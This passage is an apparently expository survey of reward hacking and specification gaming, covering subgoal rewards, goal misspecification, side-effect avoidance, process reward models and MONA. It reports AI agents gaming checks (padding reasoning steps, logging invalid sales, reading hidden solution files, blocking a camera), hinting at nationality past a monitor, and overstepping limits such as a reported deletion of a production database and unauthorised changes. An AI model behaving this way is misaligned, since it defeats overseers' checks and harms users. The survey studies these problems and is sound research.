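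Turning subgoals into a reward doesn't avoid this result, because the output is still a reward function. The robot's situation now includes the machine's state, which depends on what the detector has reported. We can define the true reward with a second copy of the machine that tracks what really happened. The environment and the two machines together form an ordinary Markov decision process, and the theorem applies to any two rewards in it. For the delivery robot, one hackable pair is going to the desk and turning the parcel in front of the camera.

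Even with a perfect detector, an agent can satisfy the subgoals without doing what was meant. In the building with two stamping desks, a reward for each stage ranked the longer trip above the shorter one, while a reward only for delivery ranked them the other way round, so the two rewards are hackable. Adding potential-based shaping to a reward doesn't create a hackable pair if the potential is zero at every ending, because the shaping then shifts every policy's return by the same amount.

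The theorem guarantees that a bad pair of policies exists, but not that training will find it or that the damage will be serious. In the two-desk example, the robot only walks five extra steps. The result also depends on which policies the agent can choose from. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set is finite and at least two policies in it lead to different behaviour, there is always an unhackable proxy that doesn't rank all the policies equally. A user can therefore be safe with an imperfect detector if none of the policies available to the robot can exploit its errors, though this is hard to guarantee for a large neural network.

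### Are conditions easier to fix?

Even if agents can exploit both, a yes-or-no condition may be easier to inspect and repair than a weighted sum. An engineer can show the stamp detector photographs of stamped and unstamped parcels and count its mistakes. A collision penalty of 5 can't be tested this way, because the right number depends on all the others. The engineer could also easily improve the Lego detector by requiring the red block to be the right way up and directly above the blue one. Nothing else on the list would have to change, whereas adding a term to a weighted sum can affect every trade-off.

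The evidence for this advantage is mostly indirect. In the mining and kitchen tasks, researchers could trace the strange behaviour to the agent's estimate of its progress, and in the mining task they could correct the estimate with a single rule. But they were experts working in small simulated worlds where they knew the truth. The robot-arm experiment shows that separate conditions can be easier to learn than a whole reward, but nobody in it had to find or repair a faulty condition. Discouragingly, Siu and colleagues found that people tended to approve faulty specifications, although those were in temporal logic and much more complicated than "the parcel bears a stamp".

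Testing a detector separately can also underestimate how often it will be wrong during training. If the camera makes no mistakes on 85 randomly chosen unstamped parcels, an engineer can be 95% confident that its error rate is below the 3.5% at which cheating becomes worthwhile. But this holds only for views like those in the test. The robot can hold a parcel at any angle and in any light, and training will favour the views that produce false reports. The engineer would learn more by training the robot, checking the parcels it delivers, and adding the views that produced false reports to the next test.

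## What happens when the user leaves something out?

Even a perfect detector can't help with a subgoal that the user never wrote. Suppose the person who sends the delivery robot believes that the only way out of the mail room leads past the desk where a clerk stamps every parcel. She asks for the robot to hold the parcel and then for the parcel to be in the office, and she doesn't mention the stamp because she thinks it will happen anyway. But a corridor also leads directly from the mail room to the office. The robot takes it and delivers an unstamped parcel.

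### Simple goals can be wrong too

Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) argue in *Goal Alignment* that the difficulty of writing reward functions, which research often blames for faulty objectives, is only part of the problem. They show that users can ask for the wrong thing even when the robot only has to reach a final goal and the outcome of each action is certain. A user chooses a goal by imagining what the robot will do to achieve it, and may be mistaken about the robot.

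In one example, a user asks a household robot for a cup of tea. The nearest leaves are poor ones at the bottom of the kitchen cupboard, so the robot uses those. The user wanted good leaves but forgot to say so, or never considered that the robot might use poor ones.

Let T(π, I, D) be the set of facts that are true after plan π, starting from situation I, according to domain model D. Let G_H be the goal the user stated and G* the goal the user really has. The stated goal is misaligned if the robot has some plan π for which

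T(π, I_R, D_R) ⊇ G_H but T(π, I_R, D_R) ⊉ G*,

where R marks the robot's own model. In other words, at least one plan achieves everything the user asked for but not everything the user wanted. Here G_H is "tea made", G* adds "good leaves used", and the plan with the poor leaves shows that the goal is misaligned. This definition is stricter than the one Rani and colleagues use, which considers only the best plans. If the good leaves were nearest, the user would get the right tea, but the goal would still be misaligned.

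Asking the user "Is that all?" wouldn't reveal the missing requirement. A user would never think to say that tea needs water, because they can't imagine making it any other way. The robot could ask whether tea needs water, but there are far too many such facts to ask about each one.

Mechergui and Sreedharan's solution is to ask the user for a plan as well. Suppose she tells the robot to fetch a ladder, put it by the cupboard, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. The robot can't climb ladders, but if it knows what she believes about it, it can simulate the plan in her model. She expects the result to be tea made with good leaves, a ladder by the cupboard, and a robot that has used the ladder. Her real goal must be some part of this result. The robot then proceeds as follows:

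1. If it can make all of these facts true, it does so without asking anything.
2. Otherwise, it asks about one fact at a time, starting with those whose answers seem most useful.
3. It stops when it has a plan that covers every fact she has confirmed and every fact it hasn't asked about, or when it learns that she wants something it can't do.

To estimate which facts she cares about, the robot looks for a reason why her plan is so long. It gives each fact f a weight of

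exp(−β |C(π_H) − C(π*_f)|),

where C counts steps, π_H is her plan, π*_f is the shortest plan in her model that achieves the stated goal and f, and β measures how closely people's plans follow the shortest one. Her plan has five steps. Suppose she believes that tea from the nearest leaves would take two. Adding "made with water" to the goal leaves the shortest plan at two steps, so with β = 1 its weight is e⁻³, or about 0.05. Adding "good leaves used" raises it to five steps, which explains her whole plan, so its weight is 1. "Ladder used" also gets a high weight, because the plan alone doesn't show whether she wanted the leaves or the ladder.

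In ten runs of the tea example, the algorithm asked 4.2 questions on average, although the ladder was the only thing the robot couldn't manage. Mechergui and Sreedharan also tested 25 problems from planning competitions, removing one fact from each goal and some details from the simulated user's model. The robot needed no questions in 13 of the problems. In the five block-stacking problems, it asked 5.2 questions on average, compared with 5.8 for asking about everything.

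The robot avoids asking questions by doing everything the user might have wanted, so it might carry a ladder to the cupboard for no reason. In the tests, it also knew exactly what the simulated user believed. Mechergui and Sreedharan expected people to find goals much easier to specify than rewards, but in the later study by Rani and colleagues, people made more mistakes with goals.

The argument also applies to ordered subgoals, because a requirement about the route, such as visiting the desk, can be expressed as a fact about the end state, such as "the robot has been to the desk".

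### One reward for two pictures of the world

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) applies the same idea to reward functions. It represents what the user wants as a set of expectations, each made up of a set of states, a comparison such as "=" or ">", and a number. The number limits how often the robot should be in those states, with later visits discounted. "Lava, = 0" means that the robot must never enter lava, and "office, > 0" means that it should reach the office. The second is a weak requirement when outcomes are uncertain, since a robot that reached the office in one run out of a hundred would satisfy it.

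A reward is *human-sufficient* if every policy the user thinks the robot might choose would meet the expectations in the user's model. It is misspecified if at least one of the best policies in the robot's model breaks an expectation. A reward can be both, in which case the user will see nothing wrong with it.

Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that sometimes no reward function suits both the user's model and the robot's. In their example, a robot can press switch A or switch B, and can do nothing after that. One switch leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe state. The user thinks A is the safe switch, but it is really B. If r_A and r_B are the rewards for pressing each switch, r_A must be greater than r_B for the user to expect the safe result, but r_B must be greater than r_A for the robot to reach the safe state.

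The proof works only because the reward depends on which switch the robot presses. A reward of 1 for reaching the safe state would suit both models. The user would expect the robot to press A, and the robot would press B. Mechergui and Sreedharan attach rewards to states in their experiments, so the example doesn't apply to them.

However, rewards for states can run into the same problem in other cases. Suppose a robot has to visit two rooms, and each room gives a fixed reward for every step the robot spends there. The user believes the robot enters the building in room A and can go through a one-way door to room B. The robot would then leave A only if B had the higher reward, so the user gives B the higher reward. But the robot actually enters in B and the door leads to A, so these rewards make it stay in B.

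Subgoals solve this problem if the user doesn't specify an order. A reward machine that gives a reward of 1 after the robot has visited both rooms works in both models. But the robot can't complete the list "room A, then room B" in the real building, because it can't go back through the door. A user who is wrong about the building can therefore do harm by specifying too much, as well as by specifying too little.

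Since the right reward may not exist, Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm tries to recover the expectations behind the user's reward. It calculates the best policies in the user's model. The user can't have meant to forbid a state that any of these policies visits, or have considered a state essential if any of them skips it. This leaves a list of states that might be forbidden and another of states that might be required. The robot looks for a policy in its own model that respects both lists, and asks about particular states only if it can't find one.

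They tested this in five kinds of grid world, with up to 144 squares, where the simulated user was wrong about things like obstacles or doors. The average number of questions ranged from 1.4 to about 14, and even the slowest setting took less than four minutes. An older question-based method solved none of the problems within half an hour. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which treats the stated reward as evidence about the intended one, violated about one to six expectations on average.

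That version of inverse reward design couldn't ask questions, while the new algorithm always got true answers to its questions. Mechergui and Sreedharan also say that their method never breaks an expectation, but the printed formula requires only that the robot visit each required state with a frequency of at least zero, which any behavior satisfies. The software presumably uses a small positive number instead.

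### Steps that seem unavoidable

*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* looks at subgoals that people leave out because they think the agent can't avoid achieving them. For example, a tourist asks for a route to an art museum, expecting to cross the river and pass through the city centre, which they want to see. The tourist doesn't know about the metro, but the agent does, and it sends them underground because some of the roads are closed.

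A bottleneck is a state that every route to the goal passes through. The river crossing is a bottleneck in the tourist's model but not in the agent's. The paper's method treats all bottlenecks in the user's model as possible unstated subgoals.

To test whether a state is a bottleneck, the software can give a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 2 for passing through the state. If the best return from the start is still positive, some route to the goal avoids the state. Otherwise, every route passes through it. The software can do this without an exact model of the user's beliefs by collecting the bottlenecks from a set of possible user models.

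The robot then tries to visit all the candidates on its way to the goal, and asks questions only if it can't. In the delivery example, the desk is a bottleneck in the sender's model, so the robot would go there without asking and the clerk would stamp the parcel. But the robot would also go there if the sender didn't care about the stamp, walking 40 steps instead of 15. If some candidates are impossible to reach, the robot asks about those first. The paper proves that asking in this order never increases the expected number of questions.

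In a maze with 64 states, the robot asked 3.2 questions on average, compared with 11.6 for a robot that asked about every bottleneck. The calculation took about five minutes, a long time for such a small maze.

The results for another test world, Four Rooms, are inconsistent. With 64 states, both robots asked 3.2 questions, so the method did not reduce the number of questions. With 16 states, the table lists 2.0 questions against 3.7, a reduction of about 46%, but gives the reduction as 0.0%. The text calls the Four Rooms results particularly strong and cites a significance test, but the test appears in a chart of running times.

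The paper also reports a study in which 54 people compared a robot that asked one targeted question with a robot that asked about everything. Of these people, 68.5% said they would buy the first robot. The preference was significant in a tour-guide scenario, where the second robot asked 22 questions, but not in an office scenario, where it asked five. The study shows that people dislike long lists of questions, but it does not show that the targeted question led to better results.

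The method assumes that users always answer correctly, but in the study only 68.1% of participants' answers matched what the researchers considered the best way to do the task, and nearly everyone got the questions about loading coffee beans wrong. If each answer had an independent 68.1% chance of being right, three answers would all be right about 32% of the time, and twelve about 1% of the time. Asking fewer questions therefore lowers the risk of a wrong answer, as well as annoying the user less, but one wrong answer could still make the robot drop a subgoal the user wanted.

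Bottlenecks also reveal only what the user considered inevitable. If the sender knew about the corridor and forgot the stamp, the desk wouldn't be a bottleneck in her model, and the robot would never ask about it. The robot also wouldn't learn about things she didn't want it to do.

### Side effects between subgoals

A list of subgoals specifies what should become true, but not what should stay the same. On its way to the desk, the delivery robot might wedge open a fire door, block a corridor with a trolley or take the only key to the mail room, without affecting its progress through the list.

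*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) proposes that when a goal leaves the robot a choice, it should choose a plan that interferes as little as possible with what others might want to do afterwards. In the paper's main example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil on every square it touches. A beaver and a raccoon, which can't cross the oil, have three possible goals between them, which are to reach a tree, some wood and a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, it blocks all three. The truck can also clean as many as three squares, and a plan that uses this well blocks only one goal.

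Klassen and colleagues score a plan by adding up the weights of the goals it blocks:

score(π) = Σ w(goal, agent), over every goal that the agent could reach before π but not after it.

With weights of 1, the direct plan scores 3 and the careful plan scores 1. An ordinary planner can find the plan with the lowest score if the software adds some bookkeeping actions to the problem:

1. The robot acts until it reaches its own goal, and the planner saves a snapshot of the world.
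2. Starting from the snapshot, another agent tries to reach one of its goals.
3. If it succeeds, the planner marks the goal as reachable at no cost. The planner can also mark a goal as blocked, at a cost equal to its weight.
4. The world returns to the snapshot, and the planner moves on to the next goal.

A plan is finished only when every goal is marked, so the most efficient plan begins with the robot actions that block the least.

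A simpler rule would be to change as few facts as possible, but this can work badly. In the truck example, the plan with the fewest changes altered 13 facts instead of 17 and still blocked all three animal goals. In one problem about painting floor tiles, it altered two facts instead of six but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. Across the 12 test problems, ordinary plans blocked ten goals and the plans designed to protect goals blocked one. The protective plans took 14 to 97 seconds to find, compared with half a second or less for ordinary ones.

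The method needs a list of goals that others might have, and a domain model detailed enough to represent the harm. If the model has no fact for "the fire door is open", the planner can't avoid leaving it open. The method also evaluates only the state of the world after the robot has finished. If the delivery robot took the mail-room key at the start and returned it after the last subgoal, the plan would get a perfect score, even though nobody else could have entered the mail room while the robot had the key. Checking the score after every subgoal would catch this, but not harm that begins and ends within a single stage.

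Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, describe a similar case, in which an agent takes a tool from a shared shed and carries it around for a whole shift after it has stopped needing it. They propose giving the agent a share of the rewards that others are expected to receive while it works:

r = α₁ r₁ + Σ αᵢ E[rᵢ].

Here r₁ is the agent's own reward, rᵢ is the reward of another agent i, and the coefficients α determine how much each counts. Suppose every step carries a penalty of 1, and returning the tool takes the first agent four extra steps but saves another agent ten steps of waiting. With α₁ = 1, the first agent will return the tool only if the other agent's coefficient is above 0.4, so somebody has to choose weights again.

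A penalty for side effects at the end of a task can also give the agent a reason to leave the last subgoal unfinished. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues rule this out under the same conditions as the undiscounted scheme from Illanes and colleagues that penalizes every step.

Some side effects matter only when they build up. *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that speeds through puddles. A passenger may accept this once or twice, but not if the car keeps splashing pedestrians. Because the harm depends on the whole trip, the car needs a memory of what it has done.

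Their system learns this memory from trips that people have labelled by the severity of the side effects. The memory is a small state machine, and the software pairs its state with the car's, as it does with a reward machine. Of the policies that keep side effects below a limit, the car then follows the one with the highest return. The user sets the limit and how much of the original return the car may give up. This can correct an omission, but usually only after the car has caused a side effect, such as splashing somebody.

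### When agents finish anyway

Many people now give tasks to language-model agents in ordinary sentences, and they leave things out there too. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the effects in *AM-Bench*. They wrote complete instructions for 48 computer tasks, such as setting file permissions or scheduling a meeting, then removed the goal, the context or the constraints, or made them vague. They tested five models, each with four "harnesses" (the software that manages a model's tools and memory), and ran each setting three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

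| Instructions | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal blurred | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context blurred | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints blurred | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

When the goal was unclear, agents usually failed to finish, which a user would notice. When the constraints were vague or missing, agents finished only 2.1 percentage points less often on average than with complete instructions, but their compliance with the constraints fell by 73.0 points. A user who checked only the finished work would not notice the violations.

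However, the fall in compliance does not isolate the effect of omission, because the altered instructions also encouraged violations. In the scheduling task, the complete instructions prohibited access to protected profiles and "validation packets", and the tool descriptions warned that these contained private material. The version with missing constraints removed the prohibition and the warnings, and told agents to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful". The blurred version described the same tools as useful for the final submission. An agent that followed these hints broke a rule it could not have known about. The experiment therefore shows that completion rates can hide violations, but not how often agents would break an unstated rule without encouragement.

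Agents also rarely asked about constraints. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every agent that requested clarification received full instructions, the share of runs that both finished and complied would rise from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from zero to 3.2% when constraints were missing. Agents can tell when they lack a goal but often don't notice a missing constraint.

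In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied only the wording of requests to coding agents, keeping the tools and environment the same. They used 69 kinds of routine maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of a software project. Each had 32 versions, which varied in how clearly they stated the action and its target and in how much damage a mistake could do. The agents changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where they acted, depending on the agent. Vague targets were the main cause of changes to the wrong thing, and signs that a mistake would be serious barely made agents less likely to act. These rates are probably higher than in normal use, because only one version in 32 was fully explicit and the agents could act without confirmation.

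In 2026, an agent at the company PocketOS reportedly deleted the company's production database and its backups while working on a test system. The instructions didn't limit the agent to the test system. The deletion disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on the database.

Agents sometimes do too much even when the request is clear. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. In one, the user asked for a reply to a customer's email about an outage, and some agents also commented on a linked internal ticket. Of the runs that met the goal, 12.8% included a change the user hadn't authorised. This overstates the rate for finished work, because ambiguous tasks had no goal conditions and so counted as successes automatically. Among the unambiguous tasks, the figure was 4.1%.

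The benchmark detects these changes by comparing everything the agent did with a list of permitted changes. A user could add a similar rule to a subgoal sequence. For the delivery robot, the permitted changes might be the robot's position, the parcel's position and the stamp, and the robot would have to ask before changing anything else. The user might still forget to let the robot open doors, but it would then stop at the first door and ask. The rule wouldn't make the robot get the stamp, however, because taking an unstamped parcel to the office involves only permitted changes.

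## What changes when language models write the subgoals or are trained on them?

A language model can turn a sentence of instructions into subgoals, detectors and rewards, so the user doesn't have to write them. Developers also train language models with rewards for intermediate steps. Because the model chooses how many steps to write, it can get more reward by adding unnecessary ones, a problem that a fixed list of subgoals avoids.

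### From a sentence to a reward machine

Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues (2025), in *ARM-FM*, give a language model a description and a picture of a task. The model then writes

- a reward machine for the task's subgoals;
- Python code for the detectors;
- a short instruction for each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key".

A second model criticises the draft and the first revises it, for several rounds. A person can take over as the critic at any point. During training, the agent receives its current instruction as a list of numbers. Similar instructions have similar numbers, which helps the agent reuse skills. An agent trained on two tasks could solve a third made up of similar subgoals without further training.

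GPT-4o wrote the machines for the main tests. In three difficult grid-world puzzles with keys and locked doors, agents with these machines earned nearly the maximum reward, while the alternatives made no progress. In a Minecraft-like world, an agent with a machine learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond. An agent rewarded only for the diamond made almost no progress.

People had to correct the machines in three of the seven groups of tasks:

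- In one puzzle, the machine didn't allow for the agent dropping a key, much as the soccer robot's list didn't allow for losing the ball.
- In another puzzle, the machine gave too few intermediate rewards. A person suggested rewarding the agent for going through doors or entering new rooms.
- In the robot-arm tasks, the events were right but the amounts were wrong. For example, the arm would grasp an object and never move it to its destination, so a person rescaled the rewards.

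The robot-arm correction is exactly the kind of work that subgoals are supposed to save the user.

The main tests measured success by each benchmark's own reward, which is separate from the generated machine. But the agents trained on that reward plus the machine's. The tests therefore show that the machines guided training well, but not that they could have replaced the original reward.

For another 1,000 tasks, open models of various sizes wrote the machines and a different language model judged whether they were correct. Larger models did better. The judge was from the same Qwen family as one of the best performers, which may have raised that model's score.

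Creus Castanver and colleagues also argue that their machines preserve the best policy if no loop gives a net reward and the final reward is larger than everything the agent can collect before it. The building with two stamping desks is a counterexample. Both conditions hold with a reward of 0.5 for the stamp, 1 for delivery and γ = 0.99, but the robot takes the longer trip because its return is 1.09, compared with 1.08 for the shorter one.

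### Separate rewards for what to do and how to do it

Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, have a language model write two reward functions for an agent that works through a set of subtasks:

- The high-level reward r_H(o⁻, s, o) applies when the agent chooses subtask o in state s after finishing subtask o⁻.
- The low-level reward r_L(s, o, a) applies when the agent takes action a in state s while working on subtask o.

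The high-level reward can express "pick up a different kind of food from last time", and the low-level one can express "stay away from the stool while you are fetching an egg". Both are added to the existing rewards for completing the task and its subtasks.

The paper proves that these two rewards can express preferences that can't be expressed by a flat reward, which depends only on the state and action. Suppose a robot reaches the same corridor after visiting either room A or room B, and the state records only its position. The user wants it to go to room C if it came from A and to room D if it came from B. A flat reward for any given action in the corridor is the same in both cases, but r_H can differ because it depends on the previous subtask.

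The extra power comes from memory, which a reward machine also has. r_H stores only one subtask, so unlike a reward machine, it can't in general express a rule such as "never deliver the same kind of item three times in a row".

In the main experiment, GPT-4o wrote 24 candidate rewards of each type for each of three simulated worlds. The researchers discarded candidates that didn't run or that stopped the agent from completing its task. The table shows how many of the remaining policies fully met the stated preferences, according to reference rewards the researchers wrote by hand.

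| World | Preferences | Flat rewards | Two-level rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | Deliver all supplies of one type before the other, and avoid hazards while carrying them | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| iTHOR | Alternate between apples and eggs, and avoid a stool when handling eggs | 0% | 62.5% |
| Kitchen | Chop the vegetables in a given order | 10.0% | 92.9% |

These percentages exclude the discarded candidates. For the two-level rewards, they are consistent with success for 9 of the 13 remaining policies in Rescue World and 13 of the 14 in Kitchen, from 24 candidates in each.

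The comparison is also uneven in the first two worlds, because a flat reward couldn't express the preference about order there. The Kitchen result is more informative because the state contained enough information for a flat reward written by an expert to work as well as a two-level one. But only one of GPT-4o's flat rewards succeeded, because GPT-4o had to work out from coordinates whether the agent was chopping an onion. With two levels, it could refer directly to the subtask "chop onion". Language models, like people, seem to make fewer mistakes when they can name the steps.

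Thirty people also watched videos from two of the worlds and rated from 1 to 5 how well the behaviour matched the written preferences. In Rescue World, the two-level agents scored 4.64 overall, compared with 3.46 for the flat ones. In Kitchen, the two-level agents scored 4.47, compared with 1.70. The preferences came from the researchers, so the ratings don't show whether the method would capture what the raters themselves wanted.

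### Revising subtasks after watching the agent

A written list of subtasks may leave out something that becomes obvious when the agent moves. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) therefore have GPT-5 review videos of the trained agents. GPT-5 divides an instruction into subtasks, writes several candidate rewards and trains an agent on each. It then scores the videos on every subtask, picks the best candidate, and revises both the subtasks and the reward code. The process runs five times.

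In one task, a simulated humanoid had to walk behind a package, keep in contact with it and push it to a target. At first it leaned its torso against the package. This counted as a success because the package reached the target, but the robot wasn't using its hands properly. GPT-5 detected the problem, changed the subtask to require continuous contact with both hands, and made the reward for moving the package depend on that contact.

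The researchers measured success with each benchmark's own test and had GPT-4.1 rate videos for how well the behaviour followed the instruction. Both measures were separate from the generated reward. In the package task, the success rate soon reached 100% while the instruction-following rating was only 0.30 out of 1. Later revisions raised the rating to 0.68.

Across four humanoid tasks, the method averaged 0.70 for following instructions and succeeded 42% of the time. Eureka, an earlier system that revises rewards using only numerical training statistics, averaged 0.47 but succeeded slightly more often. Human-written rewards averaged 0.25 and succeeded 8% of the time. The ratings would be more convincing if people had also watched the videos, since GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 may overlook the same things.

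In tests on two tasks, video analysis improved the average rating much more than subtasks did. Adding video analysis raised the rating from 0.35 to 0.82, and then adding subtasks raised it only to 0.84. However, subtasks also raised the success rate from 83% to 100%.

The method adds up weighted rewards for the subtasks instead of tracking their order. As a result, in a basketball task, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the humanoid from throwing it. Lee and colleagues suggest telling the agent which subtask it is on, as a reward machine does.

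### When the generated reward agrees with itself

*ROSETTA*, by Srivastava, Wang and colleagues, tested staged rewards on requests in everyday language, such as "Way too fast. Let's slow it down." One language model interprets each request using earlier requests and the robot's last attempt, then plans the stages to reward. A second model writes the code. People made 116 requests, in sequences of two to four, about simulated robot arms moving balls, cubes and other objects.

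People were more satisfied with the new behaviour after 86% of the requests. Robotics experts who read the code scored it 78% for matching the request. The robots succeeded 87% of the time on average, but this only means that they met the success condition in the generated code.

When people chose among several trained policies, only 66% of their choices had the highest success rate. If the language model ignored an oddly worded request and barely changed the old reward, the robot could succeed nearly every time at the wrong task. In another case, a person asked the robot to push a ball next to a bin instead of picking it up. The policies with high success rates picked it up anyway, and the person preferred one that pushed the ball gently and ineffectively, though its success rate was zero.

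Removing stage planning lowered people's satisfaction scores by about 22%, which is better evidence for subgoals than the success rate. However, having several policies to choose from probably raised satisfaction, so a user with only one might be less satisfied.

### Rewards for steps of reasoning

When a language model learns to solve maths problems, developers can reward it for the final answer or for each step of its reasoning. A second model, called a process reward model, usually scores the steps. These step rewards resemble subgoal rewards, but nobody lists the steps in advance, so the language model can change how many rewards it receives by writing more or fewer steps.

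Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, show why adding up the scores causes problems. One of their examples is a nine-step answer, with three steps of thinking about the problem followed by six steps of a faulty solution. The scores were

0.97, 0.75, 0.99, 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22, −0.32.

The table compares this answer with two shortcuts, assuming that repeated steps would get the same scores.

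| Answer | Sum of scores | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| All nine steps | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| The thinking steps only | 2.71 | 0.75 |
| The thinking steps, written twice | 5.42 | 0.75 |

With the sum, the model gains by stopping before the solution, and gains more by repeating itself. Cheng and colleagues instead judge an answer by its worst step. Every step up to the worst one gets the lowest score as its return, and later steps get zero. In practice, they replace each score rᵢ with

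rᵢ* = rᵢ · exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T),

and add up the results as before. When T is small, nearly all the weight falls on the worst step.

Taking the minimum removes the reward for padding, since extra steps can't raise it. But it still rewards stopping early. In the table, three good thinking steps with no solution score better than a complete answer with a mistake in it.

The experiments support this. With summed scores, a model with 7 billion parameters collapsed after 25 training steps, and by step 80 its average on five maths tests had fallen from 39.5% to about 30%. With the worst-step rule, training was stable for over 200 steps. Around step 270, however, the model again began to get high scores without solving the problems, by writing "Thank you" or nothing at all. The process reward model scored these replies highly because it reads from left to right and couldn't take into account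 that nothing else would follow.

Checking some final answers helped. The table shows the best saved version of each model, so it leaves out any later collapse.

| Training reward | Average on five tests |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 39.5% |
| Correct final answers | 48.3% |
| Step scores, worst-step rule | 49.3% |
| Step scores, plus answer checks on 10% of problems | 53.3% |

The combined method's lead comes almost entirely from one test, AMC23. Without it, the three trained models average 45.3%, 45.4% and 46.0%. The stronger benefits are that training with step scores reached the same accuracy in about 30% as many training steps, and that the answer checks prevented the collapse at training step 270. Even so, doubling the weight of the step scores in another model ruined its training within five training steps, because the checker accepted long, repetitive answers.

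But averaging the scores can reward models for adding unnecessary steps. If one step in five is wrong, adding five trivial correct steps raises the share of correct steps from 80% to 90%. In *ScalePRM* (2025), models wrote more and more steps when the average step score made up 40% of the reward. Another method divided the step rewards by the number of steps, and models put the whole solution in a single step unless the researchers added a penalty.

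Other researchers have penalised padding directly. In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026), models wrote correct sentences that added no information, so the method compares each sentence with the most similar earlier one and penalises it if it adds too little. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes models that repeat early steps to collect partial credit. Its reward function subtracts 0.3 for looping without reaching the right answer, and gives the exact answer a base reward of 1 regardless of the steps.

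Some attempts to reward steps have failed. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports testing many designs on three model sizes and two datasets. None gave a useful learning signal, and a reward that looked plausible for algebra didn't carry over to logic.

### Rewarding each step by foresight

The problems so far come partly from how the rewards for different steps combine. An agent can also use an early step to make a later reward easier to get. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind, remove this incentive by training each step only on its own reward. To keep the agent from being short-sighted, an overseer adds a reward for how useful the action looks for the future. The agent chooses the action a in state s that maximises

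r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval. Later rewards don't count, so the agent gains nothing now by setting up a trick for later.

The paper tests this in three settings:

- **Writing code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a solution, which got a reward for passing those tests. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very simple tests that a bad solution could pass.
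- **Judging loans.** A language model summarised an application without mentioning nationality and then made a decision from the summary. Nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, which a monitor failed to notice.
- **Pushing boxes.** An agent in a grid world got 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera was supposed to end the run after the first box. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera with one box and then push in both. This earns an extra 1, so it is worthwhile unless it takes at least 100 extra steps.

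MONA prevented all three tricks. In the coding and loan experiments, it used the same rewards as ordinary training. Its coding agent got a lower reward in training but did much better on a separate set of high-quality tests. The coding experiment is less realistic because the researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer at first, so that training could improve it.

The method doesn't prevent gaming within a single step. The coding agent could still write a solution that recognises the test cases and returns the expected outputs. The designer therefore has to make each step small enough for the overseer to judge.

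MONA's main drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think better monitoring is enough.

The delivery robot faces the same trade-off when the nearer stamping desk is in the room that locks behind it. An overseer who knew about the lock could give that desk low approval, but one who didn't might approve of it because it is closer, and the robot would get no feedback that the choice was wrong.

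The overseer also can't base its approval on what happens after the agent acts. In one version of the loan test, approval depended on the decisions that another, fixed model made from the summaries, and the agent soon learned to hint at nationality to that model.

### How often do current models game their tasks?

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) measured gaming by planting opportunities for it in 21 text games, so that software could detect every attempt without a person or another model to judge. Twelve language models played each game in runs of three, with access to a set of files. On average, they used a planted shortcut in 17.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, and also depended on the kind of shortcut.

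| Planted shortcut | Average share of runs |
|---|---|
| Exploit a bug in the game's code | 34.8% |
| Read the opponent's instructions | 17.5% |
| Read a hidden file with the solution | 12.7% |
| Insert text into what the opponent reads | 3.8% |

A model that avoided one shortcut could still take another. GPT-5.4 never opened the solution file but exploited the bug in 28% of runs. The measure is strict in one respect, because opening the solution file counts as taking the shortcut even if the model doesn't use the answer.

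Most of the models gamed the task more as the games got harder, for example when a word game allowed fewer guesses. When three models played ten word games in a row with memory of the earlier ones, they often took several games to find the shortcut, but after using it successfully once, they nearly always used it again.

Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, used eight settings closer to office and coding work. In one, a model had to record enough confirmed sales to reach a quota, but there weren't enough valid sales. In another, it had to answer questions stored in files, but one file was empty and the check accepted any answer in the right format. Both targets work like subgoals with weak detectors, and models reached them by logging invalid sales or inventing an answer. Every frontier model tested gamed the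 task at least sometimes in most of the settings. Grok 4 did so most often, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 did so least often.

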